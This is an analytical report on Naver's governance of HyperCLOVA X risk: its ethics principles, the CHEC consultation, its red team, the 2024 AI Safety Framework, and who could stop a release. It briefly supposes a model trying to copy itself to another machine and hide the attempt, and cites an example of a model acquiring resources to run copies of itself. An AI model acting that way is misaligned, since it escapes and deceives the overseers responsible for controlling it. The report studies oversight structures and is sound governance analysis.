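# Who assesses AI risk at Naver, who decides, and who could stop a HyperCLOVA X release

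## Naver, HyperCLOVA X and AI review before June 2024

Naver is a South Korean internet company that builds its own large language models under the name HyperCLOVA X. Large language models are AI systems that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of text. When one of Naver's models looks dangerous, who finds out, whom do they tell, and who can stop its release?

Naver's AI Safety Framework of 17 June 2024 and its second version, ASF 2.0, of 7 July 2026 set out who assesses AI risk, who decides and who could stop a release. By June 2024 the company already had ethical principles, a consultation procedure for AI services, a team that attacked its own models and a safety unit under the chief executive. At an international summit in May 2024, it had also promised not to release a model whose risks it could not contain.

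### The company and the model

In *AI for people*, a case study it wrote in 2023 for Futurium, the European Commission's online forum, Naver called itself Korea's leading platform company, with services including a search portal and an e-commerce platform. Its other businesses include maps, cloud computing and financial services. Naver tells advertisers that its search advertising can reach more than 54 million users, so a fault in a model behind search or shopping could affect many people at once.

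Choi Soo-yeon was chief executive of Naver Corporation when it set up its safety unit in January 2024, and she still held the post in April 2026. HyperCLOVA X comes from Naver Cloud, a subsidiary that Naver lists among its major affiliates and that had its own chief executive, Kim Yu-won, in June 2026. This matters for who could stop a release, because the highest body in Naver's frameworks is the parent company's board, while a subsidiary with its own management develops the model.

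Naver announced the first HyperCLOVA in May 2021. It had 205 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model adjusts during training, and by Naver's count only two earlier models were of that scale. A shopping feature from July 2021 used HyperCLOVA to condense all the reviews of a product into one sentence, according to a joint report by Naver and Seoul National University. HyperCLOVA X, a multilingual model centred on Korean, followed in August 2023.

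Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, Naver Cloud's own account of the project, gives the company's reasons for building the model. The first is cost. Commercial models charge by the token, a fragment of text, and models built around English split Korean into many more tokens. Naver Cloud cites an experiment in which processing Korean on GPT-4 cost 347% more than processing English. The second is knowledge of Korea. When asked about a fifteenth-century Korean king who threw a MacBook, ChatGPT made up a story instead of rejecting the question. Naver Cloud's larger argument is for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or company owns and controls itself. Because the company presents the model as a protection for Korea's independence in AI, anyone who wanted to delay a HyperCLOVA X release would have to answer that argument as well as justify the lost revenue.

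Naver (2024) also calls HyperCLOVA X a frontier model in a blog post on its approach to AI safety. Naver uses "frontier AI" to mean the most capable systems that exist now or will exist within a few years. The label is Naver's own description of its product, not an independent ranking, but it matters because the 2024 framework sets a regular review cycle only for frontier AI.

### The AI Ethics Principles and CHEC

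Naver began its formal work on AI ethics in 2018 by consulting outside experts through the Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative (SAPI). In early February 2020 SAPI gave Naver reference material for a set of principles. Naver's policy research department then wrote a report with SAPI on the company's technology and philosophy, which became the foundation of the principles. Naver's *The Agenda Research team* (2022) describes the department's work from the inside. Naver's technical leaders reviewed a draft of the principles in November 2020. Their review led Naver to drop "reliable" from a clause on "designing a reliable and safe service", because in Korean the word could be read as "trustworthy", a much larger claim. Employees from across the company discussed the principles at an online meeting on 3 February 2021, and Naver announced them publicly two weeks later.

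The document that Naver (2021) published has five principles. They cover human-centred development, diversity, explanations that users can follow, safety in the design of services, and privacy. Everyone at Naver is to respect them when developing or using AI. The safety principle comes closest to a rule about releases, since it commits Naver to design services that do not harm people at any stage, and to pay attention to safety in design, in testing and after deployment. But the harm in view is a threat to life or physical injury from an everyday tool, and the text names no reviewer, no test and no consequence for a service that falls short. (The copy now online carries the name of the AI Safety Center on its cover, although Naver created that unit only in March 2026.)

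Naver recognized that it would need to do more than list principles to put them into practice. In its joint report with SAPI, it announced "phased experiments", beginning with an internal channel where employees developing AI services could ask questions, exchange ideas and get help from outside experts if necessary. The plan was modest. It relied on employees to raise their own doubts, so a team that had none would have had no reason to use the channel.

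Naver introduced a more structured procedure, Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations (CHEC), in November 2022. The people who plan and build a service review its possible effects on society with Naver's policy staff, who point out what could be better. The service team then improves the product, and Naver uses the case to make its principles more concrete. Naver says evaluation takes place at every step, from initial planning until after launch.

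It is much less clear who started a consultation. Park Woo-chul, a lawyer on Naver's policy and risk management side, presented CHEC at the United Nations office in Geneva in December 2024. In its two accounts of that event, Naver does not name anyone who had to open a consultation or say that one had to be completed before launch. The 2023 case study has the same gap. These sources are consistent with either a service team applying or the policy team picking out the services that worried it.

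Naver also did not state whether the advice bound the service team, though its wording suggests that it did not. The AI Safety Framework (Naver, 2024) calls CHEC "our AI ethics advisory process". Naver's press release on the Geneva event (Naver, 2024) contrasts CHEC with "unilateral inspections" and stresses collaboration that meets the needs of service managers. ASF 2.0 (Naver, 2026) describes the original CHEC as a process for re-examining the values embedded in services and for identifying and addressing concerns, then explains how CHEC 2.0 adds safety to ethics. None of these descriptions refers to approval or refusal. That the advice was not binding is still an inference from wording, and service teams may in practice have treated it as an instruction.

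There is a reasonable case for this approach. Park argued that ethical principles turn into platitudes when the people applying them do not understand how a service is developed. An adviser who joins at the planning stage can also change a design while changes are still easy, whereas an inspector who arrives at the end can do little except pass or fail the product. The approach is weak only when the team has heard the advice and wants to launch anyway. Naver described no next step for that situation, such as an appeal to a senior executive or a pause while someone else reviewed the matter.

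The 2023 case study examines CLOVA CareCall, a service that telephones people who live alone, many of them elderly, to ask how they are. At the time, it served about 15,000 single-person households through more than 70 local governments and medical and welfare institutions. Naver goes through the service principle by principle. CareCall explains when necessary that it is an AI and marks emergencies so that staff can respond immediately, and Naver asks for separate consent before it processes health information. These safeguards are sensible for a vulnerable group, but they are poor evidence of what CHEC could do. CareCall was in some cases already in use before CHEC existed, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Naver does not credit any of the safeguards to a CHEC consultation or mention a disagreement over them.

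CareCall also illustrates the limit of CHEC's scope. Naver introduced the procedure for AI services, in which a particular group of people uses a model for a particular purpose. A language model that Naver Cloud offers to other companies has no such single purpose. Naver's descriptions do not establish whether a new version of HyperCLOVA X would itself have gone through CHEC before anyone had built a service on it.

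Naver had a red team for the model itself, a group that plays the attacker and tries to make a system fail. Ha Jung-woo, then head of Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center, described its origin in an interview for The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Participates in UN AI Advisory Group Report* in May 2024. He said that even before HyperCLOVA's release, the company had seen the model as a powerful double-edged sword and had set up a separate red team to prevent dangerous use. In April 2024 Naver also held its first public-facing red-teaming exercise, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, in which participants tried to draw harmful answers from language models in seven domains, including cyberattacks and illegal content. By August 2024 it was reporting regular tests in 14 areas, among them hate speech, violence, biased information, factual errors and copyright infringement.

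Naver had a red team to look for problems, but Ha did not explain whom it reported to or what happened to a release when it found something serious. The areas Naver named mostly concern what a model writes in answer to a user, and much less what a very capable model might do outside human control, a danger that Naver explicitly addressed in June 2024.

### The Future AI Center

In a reorganisation on 1 January 2024, Naver created the Future AI Center directly under its CEO, Choi Soo-yeon. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*, which relied on industry sources, reported the change two days later. The center was to research technology for making AI safer, develop AI ethics policies, and work with joint research centers outside the company. Its remit also included the development and risk management of HyperCLOVA X.

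The newspaper described the center as responsible for advancing AI technology as well as for its safety, while Naver's own blog post of August 2024 describes a center "dedicated to AI safety research". Both accounts can be true if the center improves a model partly by making it safer. Still, staff who share responsibility for a model's progress are in a different position from staff whose only task is to look for reasons to stop it.

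Ha Jung-woo became head of Naver's safety center while continuing to lead the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, the subsidiary that made HyperCLOVA X. Holding both posts gave him close knowledge of the technology, but it also raises a question about his independence.

The size of the center is uncertain. The Asia Business Daily reported that Ha oversaw AI strategy with a team of about 100 people, who could have belonged to the new center, the AI Innovation Center or both. The report is therefore not evidence that Naver had a hundred employees working on safety.

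Ha gave the company's reason in the May interview with The Asia Business Daily. As concern about AI safety grew around the world, Naver had judged that it needed to establish "AI safety governance at the corporate level". This was a change from CHEC and the red team, because safety now had a named head, a place on the organisation chart and a direct line to the chief executive. A short path to Choi is valuable to someone with bad news about a model, since few people in between can soften it. But neither Ha's explanation nor the reported list of tasks describes the center as having blocking power, meaning recognised authority to stop or delay a release against the wishes of the team that wants it.

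### What Naver promised in Seoul

Governments had meanwhile begun to ask AI companies for more than principles. Naver attended the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, alongside representatives of 28 governments, other company executives and researchers. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists it as a signatory, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Samsung. The UK government published the text on 21 May in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more organisations had joined by February 2025.

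The signatories' main obligation was to produce a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's written plan for the severe dangers of its most capable models. In it, the developer names the dangers, explains how it will measure them, sets the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and states what it will do to stay below that level. A company that sets it before having any test results will find it harder to change the level when a launch is due.

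According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed that its published framework would outline the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable unless reduced, and the steps it would take to avoid crossing them. The companies were to release details of these thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. If mitigations could not keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also agreed to develop internal accountability and governance frameworks, keep reviewing them, and give them sufficient resources.

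The promise not to deploy is the strongest of these commitments. It went well beyond Naver's AI Ethics Principles and its descriptions of CHEC, which contain neither a threshold nor a rule against release. In Freshfields' account, however, the company decides what counts as intolerable, and the commitments are voluntary, so a government could not enforce them against Naver as it could a law. They also let each company arrange its own lines of responsibility. But to keep the promise, Naver would need a person or committee with the authority to refuse a release if a model crossed the threshold and the team behind it still wanted to release it.

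Lee Hae-jin, Naver's Global Investment Officer, spoke at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 about the need for diverse AI models that respect each region's culture and values. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"* reported that the company would release its safety guidelines in June. Naver published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June, less than four weeks after the summit.

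## The 2024 framework's risk assessments

In its June 2024 framework, Naver divides AI risks into two kinds and assesses them differently. Loss-of-control risk means AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver reviews this risk on a schedule called the risk assessment scale. Misuse risk means people using AI against its original purpose, for example to develop biochemical weapons. For this risk, Naver uses a two-by-two table called the risk assessment matrix, which links each assessment result to a release decision.

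Naver published the framework in Korean and English, and some differences between the versions change how firm a promise is. The PDFs now online must be later reissues, because they carry the AI Safety Center's name. But the English wording of both assessments matches Naver's web version of 7 August 2024, and the main numbers appear in the company's press release from the day of publication.

### The risk assessment scale

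The Korean version of Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) describes loss of control as a grave future risk that humans will no longer be able to influence AI systems, and excludes automation with today's AI from the definition. Unlike the English version, it also says that this risk does not rise steadily as performance improves, although some people believe it could appear once systems become advanced enough. The English version presents the scale as a way to see whether the risk is "positively correlated" with progress in AI. The Korean version gives a better reason for frequent reviews, because if the danger can appear abruptly, uneventful results from earlier models are weak evidence about the next one.

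Naver sorts AI into three technology levels: hyperscale, frontier and future. Only frontier AI has a review schedule. Naver will set one for future AI systems when their capabilities become clearer. For hyperscale AI, the English table gives the evaluation cycle as "Non-existent", while the Korean table has no entry.

Naver sets no numerical threshold between the levels, and HyperCLOVA X could fall into either. In the framework's closing pages, Naver says it was the third company in the world to build a "hyperscale" model of its kind, but elsewhere it calls HyperCLOVA X a frontier model. HyperCLOVA X would be reviewed every three months as a frontier model but would have no scheduled review as a hyperscale one. Naver probably meant to count it as a frontier model. However, the definition leaves unclear whether "top capabilities" means the best in the world or the best at Naver, and a model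 well behind the world's leaders would qualify only if it means the best at Naver.

Naver plans to review frontier AI every three months, and earlier if performance rises sixfold. The English version of the framework calls the quarterly review "our goal" but says Naver "will" assess a system early after a sixfold rise. In the Korean version, assessment every three months is the general rule, and the early review is only something Naver intends to do. Naver's press release presents both as fact.

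*Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how AI developers change their safety frameworks, treats a present-tense statement of practice as the strongest form of commitment, because policy documents commonly express standing duties that way. By that rule, the quarterly cycle is a firm commitment in the Korean version of Naver's framework but an aspiration in the English version. Missing a quarter would therefore break a commitment only under the Korean version.

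The scale's review schedule compares well with those of other companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in older industries. It gave Microsoft 75% for the frequency of its evaluations, which Microsoft repeats at least every six months, and noted that Microsoft did not link that frequency to the computing power used in training. Naver's framework calls for reviews twice as often and does link their frequency to training compute.

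### The sixfold trigger

Naver suggests training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, as a rough indicator of capability because larger models usually perform better. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

At that rate, a sixfold rise would take ln 6 / ln 5, or about 1.11 years, which is roughly 13 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year, which would put the sixfold rise at 15.5 to 12 months. Four quarterly reviews would therefore take place before steady growth at the central rate triggered the early one. Compute would grow only about 1.5 times in one quarter. To grow sixfold within three months, it would have to grow at an annual rate of almost 1,300 times.

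The quarterly cycle therefore sets the timing of most reviews. But Epoch AI's figure describes the most heavily trained models across the industry, not Naver's, and a single developer's models improve in jumps, with each new generation. The trigger could bring a review forward after such a jump, though never by more than three months. If Naver finished a model with ten times the training compute of its predecessor two weeks after a quarterly review, the trigger would bring the next review forward by about eleven weeks, which could be enough to put it before the launch.

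If the new model had only four times the compute and Naver released it at once, the public could have it for eleven weeks before its first scheduled loss-of-control review, because the scale doesn't require a review before release. In a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, Microsoft places its first assessments during the main training run, after it and before deployment. Naver does promise in general terms to assess risks at every stage from development to deployment, which could include a check before launch.

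There is also the question of what the sixfold rise is measured against. The Korean has only "than before". At least three baselines fit the words, and they lead to different results:

- If Naver measures from the last review of any kind, steady growth will never set off the trigger, because each quarterly review resets the count after a rise of about 1.5 times.
- If it measures from the last early review, the trigger will operate about every 13 months.
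- If it measures from the previous model, two successive models could each use three times the compute of the one before. Neither would cause an early review, although the second would have nine times the compute of the original.

The meaning of "performance" is just as uncertain. A model that scores 20% on a test cannot score 120%, so a sixfold increase has no obvious meaning on most tests. Training compute can be measured as a number, but in both languages Naver allows its use without requiring it. Compute is also an incomplete measure, because better algorithms or later adjustment can make a model more capable with little extra compute.

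Google DeepMind had addressed part of this problem a month earlier in version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced on 17 May. It contains the same two numbers as Naver's framework. Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold rise in "effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. Effective compute combines model size, the amount of data, progress in algorithms and raw compute. The second interval catches improvement through fine-tuning, whereas Naver's three months are calendar time.

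The coincidence suggests that Naver drew on the earlier document, though Naver does not credit it and the matching numbers are the only evidence. In any case, the numbers had a purpose at Google DeepMind that they lack at Naver. Google DeepMind first described the capabilities it considered dangerous. It then planned tests that would give warning while a model was still at least a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from them. The interval was a safety margin. Naver has the interval but has not described the dangerous level that a margin would protect. (Google DeepMind's wording was soft too. The critique *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* points out that the schedule was an "aim" and not a commitment.)

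Naver names no test for loss of control and no result that it would consider unacceptable. It refers to standards that it applies when looking for warning signs, but the framework does not contain them. This is a serious omission because a reviewer examining a model needs some sign that appears before humanity is disempowered. An evaluator can build a test for one of Google DeepMind's examples, a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

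*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, which helped develop the idea of such policies, finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compares. Naver's is one of the three without them, although the company promised in Seoul to set out thresholds for intolerable risk. Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 7% for risk analysis and evaluation, compared with a median of 17%.

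The comparison should not be too harsh on Naver, because all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and measures against loss of control were weak throughout the industry. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework also left AI that acts against humans for future work, while Naver at least named the danger and scheduled assessments of it.

### The risk assessment matrix

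The matrix has four outcomes, based on judgements of whether a system is for general use or a special area and whether its need for safety measures is low or high.

| | Low need for safety measures | High need for safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Low risk: deploy the system and monitor it afterwards | Risk identified: withhold it until further measures reduce the risk |
| **Special purpose** | Risk identified: provide it only to authorised users | High risk: do not deploy it |

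A tool that summarises product reviews would presumably belong in the first cell, so Naver would release it and monitor it for problems. The framework does not specify which problems would lead Naver to withdraw a system already in use.

In the authorised-users cell, Naver's English example of a special use is "biochemical weaponization". Read literally, this would let authorised users have a system for making weapons. The Korean example is the development of biochemical substances, which includes legitimate research, and Naver's press release also uses the phrase "biochemical material development". With that wording, the cell makes sense for something like a research tool that Naver provides only to qualified chemists. Naver does not specify the qualifications or who would check them.

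Naver must withhold a general-purpose system with a high need for safety measures until the risk has fallen far enough. If testers got a new HyperCLOVA X chatbot to give usable instructions for a dangerous biochemical agent, for example, Naver would add safeguards before releasing it. The framework's example of a technical measure is a safety update to HyperCLOVA X models. Naver also promises to keep capabilities meant for special areas from appearing in general use, so a model might retain the dangerous knowledge as long as ordinary users could not reach it. Since HyperCLOVA X is a general-purpose model, this is the cell most likely to delay one of its releases.

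The last cell of the framework's table covers a special-purpose system that also has a high need for safety measures. Naver calls this combination theoretical and would not deploy the system. Unlike the cell above it, this one gives no condition under which Naver could deploy the system later. In the press release, however, Naver only delays deployment, withholding systems that need extensive measures "regardless of their intended use" until it has reduced their risks. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* reported the same rule that day.

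All four outcomes depend on a system's "need for safety measures", but the matrix does not help anyone judge that need. Someone must first decide whether the system is dangerous enough to need them, and that decision settles the main question. The English version of the framework has teams "calculate the probability of risks", while the Korean version has them assess only whether a risk could occur. Neither version sets a threshold between low and high need. A product team that wanted to launch could argue that its system belonged in the other column, so it would have little reason to dispute the rule for its cell.

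The English and Korean versions also differ on the evidence Naver requires before release. In the English version, Naver "should" deploy a system only if the safeguards "have proven effective". In the Korean version, it deploys a system only when it judges that the risk has fallen sufficiently. The Korean wording is more binding but requires less proof. Naver names three datasets as part of its safety work, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, which come from research on Korean culture and society. It names no test of biochemical knowledge, although biochemical development is its main example of misuse.

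Even so, the matrix rules out releasing a system with a high-risk result. METR counts Naver among nine companies with conditions for halting deployment and quotes Naver's explanation of the matrix as evidence. METR does not include Naver among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, and Naver does not commit to stop training a high-risk system.

### The missing consequence for loss-of-control findings

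The scale has no equivalent of those four cells. If a quarterly review found that a new HyperCLOVA X model had tried to copy itself to another machine and conceal the attempt, the scale would determine when Naver should hold the next review, but not whether it should release the model.

The rule against release belongs to the matrix, which Naver assigns to misuse near the start of the framework, and not to the scale, which it assigns to loss of control. The English wording can hide this gap. It says Naver limits deployment after evaluating systems "according to the two standards", which a reader could easily take to mean the scale and the matrix. The Korean text indicates that they are the matrix's two criteria, a system's purpose and its need for safety measures, because it uses the same word here as in the earlier sentence that introduces the matrix.

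There is a good argument that Naver nevertheless meant to cover both. The framework opens with a general duty to identify, assess and manage risks at every stage, from development to deployment. Naver's Korean description of the scale includes managing risk as well as assessing it, and its press release describes the scale as a way to "evaluate and control" risk. The board, or its risk management committee, has the final decision on AI risks of either kind. A serious loss-of-control finding would also seem to create a high need for safety measures, which in the matrix is a reason to withhold a general-purpose model. Naver would also have little reason to look for a catastrophic danger every three months if it didn't intend to act on finding it.

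This is probably the right reading of Naver's purpose, but a duty to manage a risk is much less definite than a rule against release. Naver could manage a risk by delaying release, retraining the model, restricting access or monitoring it more closely. Because Naver has set no threshold, its decision-makers could accept an alarming result, choose closer monitoring and release the model without clearly breaking the framework. An employee who wanted to stop a release over misuse could point to a cell in the matrix, and the product team would then have to show that it had reduced the risk. To stop a release over a loss-of-control finding, the same employee would have to persuade Naver's decision-makers that the result was serious and justified holding back the model.

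## From the Future AI Center to the board

Naver names its decision-makers in three short lines of the 2024 framework. The Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss AI risks, a risk management working group decides which issues go to the board, and the board "(or the risk management committee)" makes the final decision. Naver promises in both languages to make this structure more concrete, and adds in the Korean version that it was still putting it in place.

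Naver's *Integrated Report 2023* (2024), its yearly account of finances and governance for investors, provides some of the missing details. The board approved the report in June 2024, the same month Naver published the framework. The report describes a working group and a board committee with the same names as those in the framework. But it covers company risks in general and decisions up to about March 2024, so applying it to AI findings takes some inference.

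Suppose a tester finds, ten days before launch, that a new HyperCLOVA X model can help users break into company networks. Who would hear about it, and what could they do?

### What the Future AI Center could do with a finding

The framework would cover the finding even if nobody had yet built a service on the model, because Naver defines AI systems in the Korean version to include both models and services. The path therefore covers more than CHEC, which Naver introduced for services.

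In principle, the finding goes first to the Future AI Center. In the English version, the center brings teams together "at the field level". The Korean version describes it as a working-level body for discussion among departments from across Naver. Naver chose different Korean words for the center's discussion, the working group's judgment and the board's decision. Taken literally, the center could examine the tester's result and form a view, but Naver does not give it the power to order more tests or to hold the launch while it deliberates.

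Naver also does not specify how a finding reaches the center. It does not list the teams that must attend or require the red team or a product team to bring its results. It also does not make the center responsible for judging whether a model's need for safety measures is low or high, which the risk assessment matrix depends on. If the product team alone judged the need to be low, the model would be ready for release before the center had discussed it.

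It is also unclear what the center passes on to the working group. It could send a written assessment with the tester's evidence attached, or someone could give a short spoken summary. A spoken summary could easily leave out a disagreement between the tester and the product team that a written assessment might include.

### The working group as gatekeeper

The working group has the most important task on the path, because the board can decide only on what it hears about. Naver does not name the group's members in the framework. In one passage of the integrated report, it lists service operations, information security and the technology committee among the participants, and in another it says that the person responsible for each area of risk attends. The areas on the accompanying chart are privacy, security, legal affairs, compliance, finance and management support. Neither AI safety nor the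 Future AI Center appears on the chart, although Naver had created the center by then. Naver may have added the center to the group after publishing the framework.

The group was a standing forum for risks too complex for a single department. It could call an emergency meeting when a serious risk arose, and it had a subgroup for operational matters, including new service launches. Naver also checked services before launch, and complicated problems from that check could go on the group's agenda. So the group could probably have looked at the tester's finding within the ten days, which is an advantage of using an existing body instead of creating one for AI.

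But Naver sets no criteria for what the group must send to the board and no deadline for sending it. It could, for example, have used the matrix to require the group to report every system with a high need for safety measures. Naver has such scales for other risks, such as service outages, which it describes in its integrated report for 2024 as graded from one to five by severity and effect on users.

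Naver also does not say what happens to issues that the group does not raise. According to the integrated report, the group both reviews and responds to risks, so it might deal with such an issue itself. In the hypothetical case, it could decide that a filter on certain requests was enough and let the launch go ahead. That might be the right decision, but no director would know about it.

There is good reason to have some kind of filter. In 2023 the board's risk management committee dealt with 12 items in six meetings. Red teams find faults in every language model, and a committee that had to hear about all of them would have time for little else. Sending up a trivial issue wastes some of the directors' time, but holding back a serious one is worse, because the issue never reaches anyone who could overrule the group. The absence of AI items from the board's agenda is therefore weak evidence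 that Naver found no serious risks.

The directors would have difficulty noticing an omission. Naver says the working group and the compliance department supply information to the risk management committee's outside directors. A director who suspected an omission would therefore have to ask the group that had made it, or a compliance department that deals mainly with the law. The framework is Naver's own policy, so breaching it need not break any law.

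The tester also has no obvious way to bypass the working group. Naver runs a 24-hour ethics hotline for employees and outsiders, which accepts anonymous reports and handled 21 of them in 2023. But the hotline is for misconduct such as bribery, violations of law and leaks of confidential information, so a tester who thinks the group has honestly misjudged a risk would have no misconduct to report.

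A smaller difference in wording affects what the directors would be asked to do. In the English version, the group determines which issues to "raise" to the board, while in the Korean version it judges what to report. Naver counts items for report separately from items for a vote. If the group put the tester's finding on the agenda as a report, the directors could hear it without deciding anything, even though the framework makes them the final decision-makers.

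### How the chief executive would find out

Naver does not give its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, a formal role in passing findings from the Future AI Center to the board. She would still probably have learned of a serious finding before the board did, because the center reported to her. She also sat on the board and took part in a separate compliance working group, which met monthly to discuss legal and strategic risks. Naver does not name her among the participants in the risk management working group.

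These are opportunities for Choi to hear about a finding, but none requires anyone to tell her. The framework has no rule on when the center must inform her or what it must include. It also has no provision for informing Naver Cloud's chief executive, whose company makes the model and would bear most of the cost of a delay.

By contrast, it is clear who is in charge during a disaster or major outage. According to Naver, the chief executive has overall command and makes the main decisions, supported by a committee of department heads, including those for risk management, information protection and infrastructure.

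The difference is partly justified, because an outage needs a decision within minutes, while a company can usually postpone a launch. Leaving the final decision to directors also means it isn't made by the executive with the most to gain from launching on time. But the directors are not there every day, and Naver does not say who would be responsible for an AI finding until they met.

### The center's independence

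Ha Jung-woo was both head of safety and a senior manager on the development side. If the center's discussions had gone against a new HyperCLOVA X model, he would have had to present that conclusion and also deal with the resulting delay.

Naver's other control functions are a fair comparison because they show how the company sets up a unit it wants to be independent. Naver describes its ethics department as an independent organisation under the chief executive that reports to her and to the board's audit committee. In its anti-corruption policy, Naver promises the responsible officer independent status and the necessary authority. Its compliance officer monitors managers and employees independently and reports to the board.

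The Future AI Center had only one of these protections: it was placed directly under the chief executive. Naver's framework does not guarantee the center's independence or give it a direct reporting line to the directors. The center could inform them only through the working group.

A direct line to the chief executive is also less useful when she has her own reasons to favour a launch. The yearly bonus for Naver's executive directors depended on revenue, earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and projects to find future sources of growth. Their share awards depended on how Naver's share price performed against those of other large Korean companies. Naver's published criteria do not include AI safety. Paying a chief executive this way is not unusual, but it is a good reason for a safety unit to have a second line to people who are paid differently, such as Naver's outside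 directors, who received a fixed amount.

Ha's double role has some merit, since he could presumably have had his own developers fix a fault without waiting for permission. A safety team with no connection to development may struggle to get access to a model or to understand what it finds. Ha told The Asia Business Daily that Naver was helping to build safety benchmarks with MLCommons, a consortium whose members include Google and Microsoft. Tests designed partly by outsiders would leave less to the judgement of any one manager, although the framework does not require Naver to use them.

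On balance, the arrangement was weak for the cases that matter most. Ha's double role would have worked well for faults that his developers could fix easily, but badly for a fault that required a long delay, because he would then have had to weigh the danger against his own schedule. The design depended on his willingness to report against his own interest. None of this shows that Ha ever played down a risk, and there is no known case in which his two roles conflicted.

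### The risk management committee

Naver's phrase "the board (or the risk management committee)" refers to two bodies with different members. In April 2024 the board had seven directors, four of whom (57%) were outside directors. Choi and Chae Seon-ju, who was in charge of external relations and ESG policy, were executive directors, and the chair, Byun Dae-gyu, was a non-executive. The risk management committee had three members, and Naver states that all of its board committees except the one for ESG consisted entirely of external, independent directors.

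Choi could therefore have voted on the tester's finding if it went to the full board, but not if it went to the committee. Naver bars directors from voting on a resolution in which they have a special interest, though a chief executive's ordinary wish to launch a product would probably not count as one. The framework does not specify who decides whether a finding goes to the board or the committee.

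The committee's independence from management is a clear advantage over the earlier steps, but it is weak on technical expertise. The four outside directors were a professor of accounting, a law professor who had been a judge, a former chief executive of a life insurer and a co-founder of the investment company Endowus. Naver sorts its directors' skills under five headings, which cover law and risk management, business and finance, industry and economics, ESG, and communication. There is no separate heading for technology, though Byun, the chair, has a doctorate in control engineering. The outside directors received ten training sessions in 2023, on business strategy, ESG and the financial environment.

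Directors can decide whether a risk is acceptable without being engineers, and much of the decision is about responsibility and the public. But they would need someone to explain how serious the tester's result was, and the people best able to explain it worked for Ha or for Naver Cloud. The framework does not provide for an outside expert to advise the directors.

The membership has changed since. The terms of two of the four outside directors were due to end in March 2025. Kim Yi-bae, an outside director, was not on the board in April 2024, but Digital Today reported that shareholders reappointed him to the audit committee on 23 March 2026. They also appointed Kim Hee-cheol as an internal director. The 2024 list therefore doesn't show who would decide under ASF 2.0, in which Naver keeps the board and this committee at the top.

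The committee's mandate does not clearly cover release decisions. The committee sets policy and strategy for risks across the company, and after something has gone wrong, it discusses the causes and possible improvements. The decision to launch a model falls between these two tasks. Elsewhere in the integrated report, Naver calls the committee the highest decision-making body for company-wide risk and says it reviews the response to serious risks. That is broad enough to cover the tester's finding, but Naver does not mention AI or product launches in either description. The board amended the committee's rules on 20 December 2023, six months before the framework, but Naver does not explain what changed.

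In 2023 the committee voted on two items and received reports on ten. Attendance by outside directors was 90%. The items that Naver identifies were all reports:

- At its fifth meeting of 2023, the committee heard the results of a corruption risk assessment.
- At its sixth meeting of 2023 and its first of 2024, it heard about company-wide risk management.
- At least once a year, it heard about compliance with the law, including competition law.

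None of these concerns AI safety or the release of a model. Naver does not identify the two items on which the committee voted.

The full board met 12 times in the same year, voted on 26 items and received reports on 21. Naver's list of the main resolutions covers accounts, dividends, bonds, share awards and dealings with affiliates, but not the release of an AI model. HyperCLOVA X came out in August 2023, and the only resolution listed for that month approved a quarterly dividend. The list leaves out reports, so directors may have heard about the model in one. But before the framework, management apparently decided whether to launch Naver's most important model.

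The list also shows that the board did not approve every proposal. In February 2023 it rejected a proposal to give executives stock options. In April it sent back a plan to transfer assets to Wattpad, a story-sharing platform that Naver owns, and approved a revised version in May. It is less clear that the directors would reject or delay a language model, because they would understand the proposal less well and hear about it from people who wanted it to go ahead.

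All of these figures predate the framework, so they can't show whether the committee has considered a HyperCLOVA X release since June 2024. Naver's corporate governance reports for later years may show this. An agenda item on AI safety would not be enough, because it could be a yearly policy report that only informed the directors. A vote on a particular model would show that Naver had used the last step of the path from the Future AI Center to the board.

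The board's schedule also creates a practical difficulty. Six meetings a year is one every two months on average, and the longest gap between full board meetings in 2023 was 55 days, from 6 September to 31 October. A finding made ten days before a launch would often need a special meeting to reach the board before release. The board can call one when necessary, and held one in 2023, but Naver's framework does not require a special meeting or make the launch wait for the directors' decision.

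### The parent's board and the subsidiary's model

The board and committee in the integrated report belong to Naver Corporation, while Naver Cloud develops HyperCLOVA X. A parent company can usually choose who runs its subsidiary, but the subsidiary is a separate company with its own directors, and a vote by the parent's board does not automatically become the subsidiary's decision. The framework does not explain how a final decision would pass from one company to the other. Choi could instruct Naver Cloud's chief executive, Naver Cloud's own board could pass a resolution, or both companies could have agreed in advance to follow the same policy.

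Naver evidently meant the framework to cover HyperCLOVA X. The framework is addressed to everyone at Naver who develops or deploys AI systems, and its example of a technical safeguard is a safety update to HyperCLOVA X. Naver's integrated report for 2025 also lists HyperCLOVA X as an internal model rather than an outside one.

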